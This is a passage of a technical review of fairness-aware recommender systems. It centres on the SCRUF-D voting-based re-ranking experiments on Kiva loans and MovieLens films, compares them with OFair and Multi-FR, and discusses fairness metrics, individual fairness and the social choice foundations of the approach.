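Counting pairwise wins takes only a little more computation than adding scores, as long as the agents vote only on the recommender's candidates. Fifty loans make 1,225 pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. If the agents could rank all 2,673 items in the Kiva dataset, a pairwise rule would require about 3.6 million comparisons for every lender who opened the site.

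## How the rules compared in experiments on loans and films

Aird and colleagues tested the allocation and choice rules together in the 2023 workshop study and again in the 2024 journal paper. Each experiment had two fairness agents. Each agent measured fairness as the share of recommendation slots that its protected items filled, divided by a target share. In the 2023 study, Copeland was generally the fairest choice rule and Rescoring was among the more accurate. In the journal paper, the researchers conclude that Rescoring is often as good as or better than the more complex rules. The two findings are more compatible than they appear because the researchers compared the rules differently.

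### Data and targets

Both studies use the Kiva data from the 2020 lottery experiments, with 4,005 lenders and 2,673 clusters of similar loans. In *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020) describe building the dataset from a year of records covering 122,464 loans and 207,875 users. They kept only the 116,650 fully funded loans and dropped lenders who had funded fewer than ten clusters.

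The Kiva experiments cover only very active lenders, about 2% of the site's users, and loans that were funded. They leave out the loans that failed to fund, which a fairness agent would most need to help.

One agent promotes large loans, which make up about 4% of the items, and the other promotes loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | 2023 workshop study | 2024 journal paper |
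|---|---|---|
| Kiva targets | Large loans 30%, low-funded countries 20% | Large loans 20%, low-funded countries 30% |
| Second dataset | 500 artificial users and 5,000 items | 6,040 people's ratings of 3,900 films (MovieLens) |
| Targets in second dataset | 25% for each agent | Films by women writers and directors 12%, non-English films 28% |
| Recommender weight | One fixed value | Several values, with the best one reported |
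| Overall fairness | Average of the two scores | L1/2 norm |

The two Kiva targets differ greatly in difficulty. The 2023 target of 30% requires three large loans in a list of ten, but a random set of 50 candidates would contain only two, so the target probably could not be met for many lenders. The journal paper's target of 20% requires only two large loans.

Both studies used biased matrix factorization as the base recommender. It predicts a rating from how generously the user rates, how highly users in general rate the item, and how well the item suits the user. Because the second of these is the same for all users, popular items tend to fill everyone's list. Aird and colleagues chose this recommender for the 2023 study because its bias toward popular items makes fair re-ranking harder.

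### One number for two agents

Aird and colleagues wanted a summary in the journal paper that would penalize a rule for helping one agent and neglecting the other. They used the L1/2 norm:

$$L_{1/2}=\frac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{\bar m_1}+\sqrt{\bar m_2}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_2$ are the agents' fairness scores over the whole experiment, rather than over the recent window that the agents themselves use. Multiplying out the square shows that L1/2 is halfway between the ordinary average and the geometric mean, $\sqrt{\bar m_1\bar m_2}$:

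| Scores | Average | L1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The last two rows show a weakness. The whole-run scores don't stop at 1, so an agent that overshoots its target raises L1/2 even though the other agent is no better off. (The factor of 1/4 is also specific to two agents. With three, it would have to be 1/9.)

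### The 2023 results

Aird and colleagues plotted accuracy against average fairness for each combination of rules. The choice rules formed clear groups, in this rough order from most accurate and least fair to least accurate and most fair:

- **Artificial data:** Ranked Pairs, Rescoring, Borda, Copeland.
- **Kiva data:** Rescoring, Borda, Ranked Pairs, Copeland.

The allocation rule mattered less, except that Weighted allocation left the agents with little effect under Copeland and Ranked Pairs. With a few exceptions, Lottery was less accurate and fairer than Least Fair. The researchers had expected Least Fair to be the less accurate of the two because it does not take compatibility into account. Least Fair also left a wider gap between the two agents' scores, so the researchers suspect that it selected one of them too rarely.

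Ranked Pairs was the least fair rule on artificial data, but its results on Kiva were close to Copeland's. The researchers attribute the poor result on artificial data to random tie-breaking, which they think matters less in noisier data like Kiva's.

That explanation is incomplete. Only one agent votes under Lottery and Least Fair, so tie-breaking could make Ranked Pairs and Copeland give different results only if the recommender's fixed weight equaled the agent's. The study doesn't state the recommender's weight.

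The researchers call the 2023 study "very preliminary". Accuracy on the artificial data is also only simulated nDCG, measured against the original order.

### Films

For the film ratings, Aird and colleagues held back the most recent 20% of each person's history and ran every combination at several recommender weights. For each combination, they reported the weight that gave the highest L1/2 while losing no more than 5% of nDCG. The table shows some of the results. The last column recalculates L1/2 with each agent's score capped at 1:

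| Choice rule | Allocation rule | nDCG | Non-English films | Films by women | L1/2 | L1/2, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranking | None | 0.0331 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Rescoring | Lottery | 0.0327 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 0.643 | 0.605 |
| Rescoring | Weighted | 0.0318 | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.730 | 0.636 |
| Borda | Weighted | 0.0318 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.660 | 0.641 |
| Copeland | Weighted | 0.0315 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 0.665 | 0.662 |
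| Ranked Pairs | Least Fair | 0.0314 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.746 | 0.664 |
| Copeland | Lottery | 0.0297 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.736 | 0.640 |

Rescoring with Weighted allocation more than doubled L1/2 and lowered nDCG by about 4%. Non-English films rose from 14% of slots to 35%. The share for films by women more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.3%, but remained far below the 12% target, and no SCRUF-D combination raised it above 5%.

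By the published L1/2, Rescoring is best for keeping accuracy high, and Ranked Pairs is best if losing nearly the full 5% of accuracy is acceptable. Borda is never the best choice, because for every Borda result, some Rescoring result is at least as accurate and has a higher L1/2.

Much of the L1/2 score for Rescoring with Weighted allocation comes from exceeding the target for non-English films. When the scores are capped so that those extra slots don't count, it falls slightly behind Borda at the same nDCG, and Weighted Copeland rises almost to the top. The researchers might have picked different recommender weights if they had capped the scores, so the last column isn't enough to determine which rule is best. But Rescoring's advantage over Borda does depend partly on counting a surplus for one group as fairness.

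The best weights for the recommender were also lower than the designers would expect in practice. The reported λ was 0.21 for Weighted Rescoring and 0.11 for Ranked Pairs with Least Fair, which gave the recommender 17% and 10% of the total weight.

Two of the Least Fair results are hard to explain. Copeland and Ranked Pairs should give the same results when a single agent votes, and under Lottery they nearly do. Under Least Fair, however, at the same λ, Copeland has an nDCG of 0.0298 and Ranked Pairs has 0.0314. The high position of Ranked Pairs with Least Fair depends on this difference.

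It is also unclear how Least Fair more than doubled the share of non-English films. Films by women never scored above 0.4, while non-English films started at 0.51, so the agent for women's films should have received nearly every visit. The agents probably used different scores during the run from those in the table, and the same mismatch seems to affect the paper's test with segmented users. The researchers have published their code and configuration files, so someone could check this.

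### Loans

The Kiva results in the journal paper look very different, because almost every combination reached both targets:

| Allocation rule | Choice rule | nDCG | L1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No re-ranking | 0.0074 | 0.255 |
| Least Fair | Any of the four | 0.0080 | 1.003 |
| Lottery | Any of the four | 0.0088 to 0.0089 | 0.998 |
| Weighted | Copeland or Ranked Pairs | 0.0090 | 0.997 |
| Weighted | Rescoring | 0.0087 | 0.998 |
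| Weighted | Borda | 0.0082 | 0.578 |

The published table appears to swap two figures for the list without re-ranking, giving it an L1/2 of 0.348 and an average of 0.255. The agents' scores of 0.656 and 0.040 give an average of 0.348 and an L1/2 of 0.255. The formula also cannot produce an L1/2 above the average.

Aird and colleagues say that the easy targets left little for the rules to trade off. The choice of allocation rule affected accuracy more than the choice of voting rule did, and Least Fair was about 11% less accurate than the most accurate combination. This is consistent with the idea that ignoring compatibility reduces accuracy, although Least Fair still did better than the list without re-ranking.

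Borda with Weighted allocation was the only combination that failed on the Kiva loans. It left one agent's score where it started, at about 0.65, and raised the other only to 0.51. The paper doesn't explain why. The same pair did about as well as other combinations on films, and Borda met both Kiva targets under Lottery and Least Fair, so this result is weak evidence against Borda.

The accuracy figures for Kiva are so low that small differences between them mean little. A lender in the data has about 28 lending actions, so the test set includes five or six of them. If the lists have ten slots, an nDCG of 0.0074 means roughly one correct recommendation for every 20 lenders, or about 200 across the dataset. The best combination, at 0.0090, would have about 250. Random lists would score around 0.003. The published tables give no margins of error, so it's unclear how much of the gap between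 0.0087 and 0.0090 is chance.

On the same data, Sonboli and colleagues report an nDCG of about 0.076 with a different form of matrix factorization, ten times the journal paper's baseline. They may have split the data differently, and predicting a person's latest choices is usually harder than predicting a random sample of them. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the journal paper's recommender was poorly suited to Kiva.

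### Why the rules came out in a different order

The 2023 study compares the rules at one fixed recommender weight. At a weight where Copeland moves all of an agent's protected items to the top, Rescoring may leave many of them where they were, so the comparison mostly shows how strongly each rule intervenes at that weight. It can't show whether Rescoring would match Copeland's fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy if the recommender had less weight.

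The journal paper tunes the weights, and its film results suggest that Rescoring can do this. Copeland with Lottery has an L1/2 of 0.736 and loses 10% of nDCG. Rescoring with Weighted allocation has nearly the same L1/2, 0.730, and loses 4%. So Copeland can be the fairest rule at a fixed weight while Rescoring gives a better trade once both are tuned. (With capped scores, the two are still almost level on fairness, at 0.640 and 0.636.)

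Tuning helps Rescoring more than the pairwise rules, which have no milder version when only one agent votes. On films, three of the four combinations of a pairwise rule with a single voting agent exceeded the 5% limit at every weight.

The fairness target also affects how the rules rank. When the target is hard to meet, an agent's fairness score stays below 1, so the agent keeps acting and the differences between rules build up. With an easy target, the score reaches 1 under every rule, the agent stops acting, and the rules produce similar results. This probably explains much of the contrast between the two sets of Kiva results. The target was three large loans in every ten slots in the 2023 study, where the rules fell into clear groups, and two in the journal paper, where there were almost no such groups.

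The tuned comparison is more useful to a system designer, since nobody would deploy a rule without adjusting its weight. But the researchers appear to have chosen each λ using the same held-out choices on which they reported accuracy and fairness. Picking the best of several results on the test data tends to make every rule look better than it is, especially rules with more distinct settings. They could have avoided this by choosing λ on one part of the data and reporting results on another.

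### When fairness and accuracy rise together

On films, Aird and colleagues found a "win-win" region for Rescoring with Weighted allocation, where slightly lowering the recommender weight raised both fairness and nDCG. Re-ranking would always reduce accuracy if the recommender's order were correct, so a gain means that the order contained mistakes that the agents happened to fix.

Suppose a viewer's list ranks a popular film third, with a predicted rating of 4.0, and a protected (non-English) film fourth, with 3.9. Boosting the protected film's score by 0.2 swaps them. The swap raises DCG by 0.07 if the viewer later watched only the protected film, and lowers it by the same amount if the viewer watched only the popular one. Over many such pairs, accuracy improves if the protected film is the one watched more than half the time. That can easily happen when the recommender overrates popular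 films and protected films are mostly less popular.

The gain disappears as the agents get more weight. Larger boosts move protected films above others with much higher predicted ratings, and the recommender's original order is more likely to be correct when the predicted ratings are that far apart. This may also be why the region appears with Rescoring and Weighted allocation. Rescoring mainly reorders items with close scores, and Weighted allocation splits the boost between two agents, which keeps each change small.

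On Kiva, all twelve combinations improved both measures. These results are an exception to the tension between fairness and accuracy that *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* describes as a recurring finding of the SCRUF-D research.

These results are a weak basis for optimism, though. The baseline list was only about two and a half times as good as a random one, so reordering it could lose little accuracy. Promoting the same loans might well have lowered accuracy with the better recommender that Sonboli and colleagues used. In their experiments on Kiva, raising the exposure of protected loans did lower nDCG.

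### OFair

The journal paper compares SCRUF-D with two earlier methods that can handle several fairness concerns. Sonboli and colleagues designed OFair, which re-ranks a recommender's list as SCRUF-D does but has no separate agents and no vote. It builds the new list one item at a time. At each step it adds the item $v$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{rec}(v)-(1-\lambda)\sum_{v'\in S}\text{sim}(v,v')$$

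where $\text{rec}(v)$ is the recommender's score, $S$ is the list so far and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two items are. The penalty makes OFair prefer items unlike those already on the list. The similarity measure gives protected features 100 times the weight of other features, and it gives more weight to features on which the user's past choices vary. A lender who funds many sectors but only one country would therefore get more variety in sectors than in countries.

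When Sonboli and colleagues tested their method on Kiva, it filled 20% of slots with loans from 23 rarely seen countries or for five rarely seen purposes, at a 2% loss of nDCG. A standard method for adding variety reached 13% at the same loss.

OFair did worse than SCRUF-D in the journal paper. On films, its nDCG fell by 21% and its L1/2 was 0.509. On Kiva, it matched Least Fair's nDCG of 0.0080, but its L1/2 was only 0.553.

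The comparison favors SCRUF-D in two ways. L1/2 measures progress toward targets that SCRUF-D's agents have and OFair doesn't. OFair also keeps no record of earlier lists, so it can't promote protected items more when they fall behind or stop when they have had enough exposure. Those are real advantages of SCRUF-D, but they make it hard to tell from the result whether voting is a better way to combine concerns. A fairer test would give OFair the same targets and let it adjust its weights over time.

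The journal paper lists OFair's λ as 1.0, which in the formula above would switch the penalty off and leave the recommender's order unchanged. Yet OFair's results differ from the baseline on both datasets. Aird and colleagues also say that OFair could not stay within the 5% accuracy limit on films at any setting, although values of λ close enough to 1 should barely change the order. Either λ has another meaning in their version or the listed value is wrong, so it is hard to tell how well they tuned OFair.

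### Multi-FR

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, introduced Multi-FR, which trains a recommender to be fair from the start instead of reordering its output. Each training step goes roughly as follows:

1. Measure the error on each goal. One error is for accuracy, and the others are for fairness to users or to providers.
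2. Work out how the model would have to change to reduce each error.
3. Find a mix of these changes that makes no goal worse and, where possible, improves them all.
4. Update the model in that direction.

Wu and colleagues aim to train a Pareto optimal model, which cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Many models can satisfy that condition, so they train five and keep the one whose worst error is smallest.

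The results in the journal paper are extreme. The L1/2 figures below follow the formula, because the published table swaps L1/2 and the average for Multi-FR too:

| | nDCG without re-ranking | Multi-FR's nDCG | Multi-FR's L1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.0331 | 0.0076 | 1.383 |
| Kiva | 0.0074 | 0.0262 | 0.530 |

On films, Multi-FR was the only method to reach the target for women's films. It gave them 1.7 times their target share, but its nDCG was 77% below the baseline, about what random lists would get. On Kiva, it was by far the most accurate method but missed both targets. Aird and colleagues write that SCRUF-D combinations dominate both OFair and Multi-FR on films, meaning they do at least as well on both measures and better on one. This is true for OFair but not for Multi-FR, which has the highest L1/2 of any method on films.

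Several differences make these figures a poor test of the two designs:

- Multi-FR's high accuracy on Kiva may only mean that its own recommender suited the data better than biased matrix factorization did.
- It measures exposure with more credit for higher places, while the journal paper counts slots. A method can do well on one measure and miss on the other.
- It needs groups that don't overlap, so the researchers had to create a separate group for items with both protected features and give it a target of its own.
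- It has no setting that trades accuracy for fairness, so they could not hold it to a 5% loss as they did with SCRUF-D.

Multi-FR lost much less accuracy in its designers' own tests. Wu and colleagues used a smaller MovieLens dataset with lists of ten and reported an nDCG of 0.252, about 5% below the 0.264 for the same recommender without fairness goals. They used other fairness goals and a random split of the data, which is easier to predict than people's latest choices. Still, the gap between this 5% loss and the 77% loss in the journal paper suggests that something about the journal paper's setup suited Multi-FR badly. One way to make the comparison more even would be to run SCRUF-D on top of the recommender that Wu and colleagues used, with the same targets for both.

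### Exposure is not lending

The fairness scores in both studies measure exposure, whether or not anyone responds to it. On Kiva, if a large loan appears on 1,000 lists without attracting a lender, the borrower gains nothing. Aird and colleagues suggest that the system could learn how exposure leads to use.

The nDCG figures don't separate correct recommendations of protected items from those of unprotected items. If a rule raises nDCG from 0.0074 to 0.0090, the gain could come from large loans that lenders had overlooked or from ordinary loans that moved up by chance. The researchers could have counted the correct recommendations of protected items separately with the data they had. A live test could also measure whether loans from low-funded countries reach full funding more often, and whether other loans are funded less often as a result.

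It is also uncertain whether the results would hold with more agents. Aird and colleagues expect findings from two agents to carry over to larger groups because voting rules are designed for many voters. That seems plausible for Rescoring but less so for Copeland and Ranked Pairs, since protected items are less likely to win majorities as the number of agents grows. The pairwise rules' high fairness scores in these experiments may be due in large part to the small number of voters.

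## Agents that define fairness differently

Both agents in the two-agent experiments measured fairness by counting slots, so those experiments could not show whether SCRUF-D can combine fairness concerns that use different measures. The ability to combine them is one of the main reasons for giving each concern its own agent. Aird and colleagues tested it in a 2024 study of heterogeneous fairness, using three group metrics. In 2025, they extended the work to include fairness to individual providers.

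### Three ways to score a list

The three metrics reward different things:

- **Proportion** is the share of slots that protected items fill, compared with a target.
- **Rank-discounted utility** gives protected items more credit near the top of the list, then adjusts for the size of the group.
- **Reciprocal rank** is 1 divided by the position of the first protected item. It is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for fourth.

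Suppose a lender sees five loans, and loans from low-funded countries make up 40% of the catalogue. The proportion target is also 40%. For rank-discounted utility, a simple version treats all loans as equally useful, takes the protected loans' share of the total position weight and divides it by 40%. Here is how the metrics score three possible lists:

| Places of the protected loans | Proportion | Rank-discounted utility | Reciprocal rank |
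|---|---|---|---|
| 1st only | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2nd and 4th | 1 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 4th and 5th | 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The first list scores lowest on proportion and highest on reciprocal rank. Moving a protected loan from fifth place to first doesn't change the proportion, and adding a second protected loan below an existing one doesn't change the reciprocal rank.

These differences affect which agent acts next. Suppose three agents cover the same loans, each using one of the metrics, and a lender is equally compatible with all of them. If the record contains only the first list, the Lottery rule gives the proportion agent a 77% chance of acting and the reciprocal-rank agent no chance. If the record contains only the last list, the reciprocal-rank agent has a 71% chance and the proportion agent has no chance.

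But all three agents would submit the same ballot, with loans from low-funded countries at the top. The metric determines only when an agent starts and stops acting.

The best metric depends on how people see the list. Reciprocal rank suits an email that features one loan, and proportion suits a page that lenders scroll through. Averages of either metric can mislead. If a protected loan comes first on half the lists and none appears on the other half, the average reciprocal rank is 0.5, the same as if the first protected loan was always second.

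### Three agents on loans and films

Aird and colleagues ran three agents on a microlending dataset and three on film ratings. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The recommender had a weight of 0.6, and Rescoring used a boost, δ, of 0.5.

On the loans, Rescoring raised the L1/2 norm above 0.9 without noticeably reducing accuracy. If no score can exceed 1, this means that even the lowest-scoring of the three agents scored at least 0.72.

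Borda changed the results least, and Copeland changed them more than Borda but less than Rescoring. Lottery allocation did about as well as Weighted on the loans but reduced accuracy more on the films.

The settings explain much of the difference between Rescoring and Borda. Suppose the lender sees ten loans, and an agent protects one loan but otherwise copies the recommender's order. If the recommender has 60% of the weight and Lottery gives the agent the other 40%, Borda can bring the protected loan into the top ten only if the recommender ranked it 16th or higher. If Weighted instead splits that 40% equally among three agents, and the other two copy the recommender's ranking of this loan, the recommender must have ranked it 11th or higher.

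Rescoring depends on the gaps between scores instead. With the same weights, its boost equals 0.33 on the recommender's scale under Lottery and 0.11 under Weighted. If the recommender's top 50 scores for a lender are close together, a boost of 0.33 could move a loan up from near the bottom of the candidates. The larger boost may also explain why Lottery loses more accuracy on films, because it can move a film past others that the viewer would like much more.

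Copeland had more effect than Borda, which is harder to explain. A recommender with 60% of the weight wins every pairwise comparison in which it has a preference, so Copeland should have had less effect.

One possible explanation is that the software scaled the weight as in the journal paper, which would have left the recommender with only 37.5% of the total. Two of three equally weighted agents could then have outvoted it, at least with binary ballots, so Copeland would have had a moderate effect under Weighted. Under Lottery, however, the chosen agent would have won every disagreement, so Copeland's effect should have been very large. It's hard to draw a conclusion about Copeland from this study without knowing which scale the software used.

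Like the 2023 study, this one compared the rules at a single recommender weight, so Borda might have come closer to Rescoring if the weight had been tuned. But that comparison doesn't affect the study's main finding that at least one simple rule served three agents well on the loan data, even though the agents' scores didn't all measure the same thing.

### Fairness to each borrower

Researchers have traditionally studied group and individual fairness separately, according to the survey *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). In *Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice*, Aird, Stefancova and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier experiments to individual fairness for providers. They showed on several datasets that SCRUF-D's approach could pursue both kinds of fairness jointly. Individual and group fairness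 rose together for some groups, but for others one rose as the other fell.

An agent for individual fairness has to favor whichever loans have received less exposure than they are due. Those loans change after every visit, so the agent can't rely on a fixed set of protected items. Someone also has to decide what each loan is due, which could be an equal share of the slots or a share in proportion to its relevance to lenders.

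The Kiva data used in the two-agent experiments shows how an individual agent could conflict with a group agent. Large loans make up about 4% of the items, and the journal paper set a target of 20% of slots for them. Suppose the individual agent seeks equal exposure for every item:

| Large loans' share of slots | Average exposure of a large loan, relative to other loans | Effect of giving large loans another slot |
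|---|---|---|
| 2% | About half | Exposure becomes more equal |
| 4% | The same | None of the gap between the groups remains to close |
| 20% | Six times as much | Exposure becomes less equal |

The two agents therefore agree until large loans reach 4% of slots, and oppose each other above that. A group with a target close to its share of the catalogue would cause much less conflict. This could explain the mixture of agreement and conflict that Aird and colleagues found, but so could differences in how exposure is spread within each group.

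If the individual agent instead aims for exposure in proportion to relevance, the conflict begins when a group's share of exposure reaches its share of total relevance. The recommender's relevance estimates are probably low for loans that lenders tend to pass over, so the conflict would begin sooner for those loans. If an organization promotes them to compensate for past neglect, the individual agent would then work against that policy.

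Group and individual fairness agents are more likely to help each other within a group. Suppose Kiva has 100 loans from low-funded countries and wants them to fill 300 of the next 1,000 slots. A recommender biased toward popular items might put the same ten of these loans near the top for every lender. Each of the ten would get 30 slots, and the other 90 would get none. The group agent would still report a perfect score. An individual agent could spread the 300 slots more evenly without taking any from the group.

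Individual fairness also needs a longer record of past lists. The 2023 study used a record of 100 visits. If each visit shows ten items, that record has 1,000 slots, but the Kiva dataset has 2,673 items, and showing each one once takes at least 268 visits. With the 100-visit record, an agent that scored the share of items shown could never score above 0.37, so it would keep claiming visits however well the system did.

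Even then, the result would not be fair to every borrower, because each item in that dataset is a cluster of similar loans. Two clusters could get equal exposure even if one contains many more loans than the other.

### Equal groups, unequal people

A good score for a group can hide large differences between its members. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measures how large these differences can be among users of recommender systems. Its results concern the quality of the recommendations they receive, not the exposure of providers.

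The researchers used four language models to recommend films, jobs and music. Each model made recommendations from a user's history, once with personal attributes such as age and gender in the prompt and once without, for eight runs per dataset. The researchers then compared nDCG between groups of users and between individual users. For films, for example, they grouped users by the combination of gender, age and whether they worked.

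One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Suppose two groups each contain one user with an nDCG of 1 and one with 0. Both groups average 0.5, so the Gini index between the groups is 0, but among the four individuals it is 0.5.

The table shows the results for one model, GLM-4-9B, without personal attributes in the prompt:

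| Dataset | Users with at least one correct recommendation | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 38% | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Jobs | 5% | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music | 66% | 0.162 | 0.462 |

For films and music, the groups received fairly similar recommendations on average, while individual users received very different ones. The job recommendations were unequal by both measures. Half the job groups had seven users or fewer, so one correct recommendation could greatly change a group's average.

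Most of the inequality between individuals comes from users who got no correct recommendations. If everyone with at least one correct recommendation had the same nDCG, the individual Gini index would still be 0.62, because 62% of users scored 0. Some of those users may have been recommended films they would have enjoyed but had not rated in the test data, so the individual Gini index probably overstates how unequally the system treated people.

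The choice of measure also affects how systems compare. Rampisela and colleagues found that no measure of individual fairness consistently ranked the systems in the same order as any measure of group fairness. With the Gini index, however, the fairest system for groups was also the fairest for individuals on all three datasets. For films, the fairest system by standard deviation between individuals had the lowest nDCG of the eight, at 0.140 against 0.231 for the most accurate, and many of its users were equal because none of them received useful recommendations.

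Averages can hide unequal exposure among providers in the same way, as the example with ten popular loans shows. But we can't infer the size of the gaps in exposure from the gaps that Rampisela and colleagues found, because a user's score depends on whether the system made a correct recommendation, while exposure depends only on which items it displayed.

### Agents for users

SCRUF-D's published results are about fairness for providers. In *Towards Transparent Recommender Systems via Argumentation Frameworks* (2025), Stefancova, who worked on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reports that SCRUF-D supports group and individual fairness for providers. Fairness for consumers is in the research plan but not in the results. In *Fair Agents* (2026), Forster, Müllner and colleagues also propose separate agents for users and providers but have not tested them.

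Some consumer concerns, such as matching risky loans with lenders who accept risk, would fit the existing design. An agent that aims to give every group of lenders equally accurate recommendations would be harder to fit.

Such an agent would have trouble measuring its success. Counting large loans requires only a record of what the system displayed, but accuracy depends on what lenders wanted, so the agent would need to know which recommendations they accepted. Lenders who visit rarely would provide little of that information.

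The agent would also need something useful to vote for. If other agents have made the lists worse for one group of lenders, it can support the recommender's original order for that group. If the recommender itself serves the group badly, the agent would need a better prediction of what those lenders want, and an engineer who had one would do better to put it into the recommender.

Economists test fairness between people by envy-freeness, which means that nobody would rather have someone else's share. A weaker version, envy-freeness up to one item, allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair* that envy is not an appropriate measure of fairness when recommendations are personalized.

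The envy test can miss unequal service. Suppose two lenders each get a list of ten loans. One wants only arts loans and finds one good loan, while the other wants only farming loans and finds ten. The arts lender has no use for farming loans and so doesn't envy the other lender. The test therefore detects no unfairness, even though the system served the farming lender much better. In this case, a consumer agent that measures fairness by envy would report a perfect score and never act.

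### More than three agents

The published group-fairness experiments used two or three agents at a time, while Aird and colleagues expect an organization like Kiva to need five to ten. The results of moving from two agents to three are encouraging, but they don't show what happens when many more agents compete for the same visits.

With the 2024 study's settings, increasing the number of equally weighted agents from three to ten would shrink each agent's Rescoring boost under Weighted allocation from 0.11 to 0.03, so loans that only one agent supports would rarely move far in the ranking.

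Lottery keeps the boost at 0.33 but gives each agent fewer visits. Suppose each agent protects a separate group of loans that fills 2% of slots without help, and each has a target of 10%. If the agents act equally often, this is how much of the list an agent's loans must fill when it acts:

| Number of agents | Share of visits for each | Share of the list needed when acting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 26% |
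| 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |

With ten agents and ten slots, a lender would see about eight loans for the same concern. The recommender's 50 candidates might not include that many, and even if they did, a lender with broad tastes might dislike such a narrow list. If the groups overlapped, the targets would be easier to meet, since one loan could count toward several.

Designers would also have more possible conflicts to look for, because three agents form three pairs and ten form 45. The 2025 results show that a fairness concern can help one group and work against another, so a designer can't assume a new agent will affect all existing ones in the same way. Adding agents one at a time and checking every fairness score after each addition would at least show which combinations cause problems.

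## What voting theory guarantees and what it does not

Scholars have studied voting rules since the 18th century and proved what many of them can and cannot do. In the 2023 study, Aird and colleagues count this as an advantage of SCRUF-D, because designers can choose rules "for which formal properties are known". Some of those properties carry over to SCRUF-D, but others depend on assumptions that don't hold there.

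### The case for social choice

Sonboli and colleagues argued in 2020 that social choice is a more flexible and realistic framework for fairness than optimizing an objective. Together with the later papers, their argument has three premises:

1. An organization usually has several fairness concerns.
2. The concerns differ in form, so a single definition of fairness won't cover them.
3. Voting rules combine the preferences of different parties, and theorists know how the rules behave.

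The Kiva interviews and the experiments with three different metrics support the first two premises. Those premises count against using one fixed measure of fairness, but not against optimization in general. Multi-FR optimizes several goals at once, and an engineer could add up penalties that measure different things. The case for voting in particular therefore depends mostly on the third premise.

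Sonboli and colleagues also argue that fairness is a social and political matter, and that voting keeps the parties' preferences visible instead of hiding them inside a machine-learning model. That is a good reason to keep fairness concerns separate and readable, though an objective with clearly labeled terms would be readable too.

### Rescoring is a weighted sum

Rescoring, which did well in the experiments, is hard to tell apart from optimization. Aird and colleagues describe it as a linear combination of scores. Showing the ten loans with the highest weighted sums maximizes the total of those sums, so the system optimizes a single objective at each visit.

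Even the allocation weights resemble something an optimizer would use. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(1-m_i)^2$, where $m_i$ is the share of slots that agent $i$'s loans fill, divided by the target share $t_i$. As that share rises, the penalty falls at the rate

$$\frac{1-m_i}{t_i}$$

An optimizer that reduced the penalty in small steps would therefore boost each agent's loans in proportion to its shortfall, $1-m_i$. The agent's boost, δ, could include the division by $t_i$. Weighted allocation does much the same, but it also multiplies by compatibility and makes the weights sum to 1.

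SCRUF-D's designers can reply that its weights change based on past lists, and that an engineer can replace an agent without retraining the recommender. These are advantages over methods that build fairness into training, but not over optimization-based re-rankers.

*The Attention Market* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a re-ranker of this kind called ManifoldRank. It assigns each item to a group and keeps a running total of what each group has received. When a user arrives, it adjusts the recommender's scores to favor groups that have received less. The adjustment is larger for users whose predicted scores suggest broad tastes, much as SCRUF-D uses compatibility. ManifoldRank also requires no retraining. In tests on seven datasets, with accuracy kept above 99% of the original, it was fairer than all five rival re-rankers in 41 of 42 comparisons.

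ManifoldRank lacks SCRUF-D's separate agents. It applies one fairness function to all groups and, like Multi-FR, needs groups that don't overlap. SCRUF-D, unlike ManifoldRank, lets a designer measure large loans by reciprocal rank and low-funded countries by proportion, and count one loan toward both. But that advantage comes from keeping the concerns in separate components, and it would remain if every system used Rescoring and the process weren't described as voting.

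### Adding or multiplying

Optimization can also provide fairness guarantees, depending on the objective. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2026) studies services such as dating sites, where people on both sides receive recommendations. It compares maximizing the sum of everyone's expected matches with maximizing their product, which economists call Nash social welfare.

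In one example, Ana and Ben compete for the top place on a third person's list. Suppose the third person always looks at first place and looks at second place half the time. If they look, they are certain to choose Ana and have a 0.9 probability of choosing Ben, and both would accept.

| Order | Ana's expected matches | Ben's expected matches | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always first | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
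| Each first half the time | 0.75 | 0.675 | 1.425 | 0.51 |

The sum is highest when Ana is always first, and the product is highest when the two take turns. Taking turns reduces the number of matches by less than 2%.

Tomita and Yokoyama prove that the result is Pareto optimal if everyone has some chance of a match and each side's recommendations maximize that side's product, given the other side's recommendations. This means no change to one side's recommendations could help one person on that side without hurting another. If everyone also has enough close substitutes, the result is nearly envy-free. Their algorithm improves one side at a time and may not reach such a solution, although it left almost no envy in their experiments.

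Nash social welfare comes from research on fair division, so this method belongs to both social choice and optimization. The choice of what to maximize therefore matters more than the distinction between the two fields.

### What adding scores assumes

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

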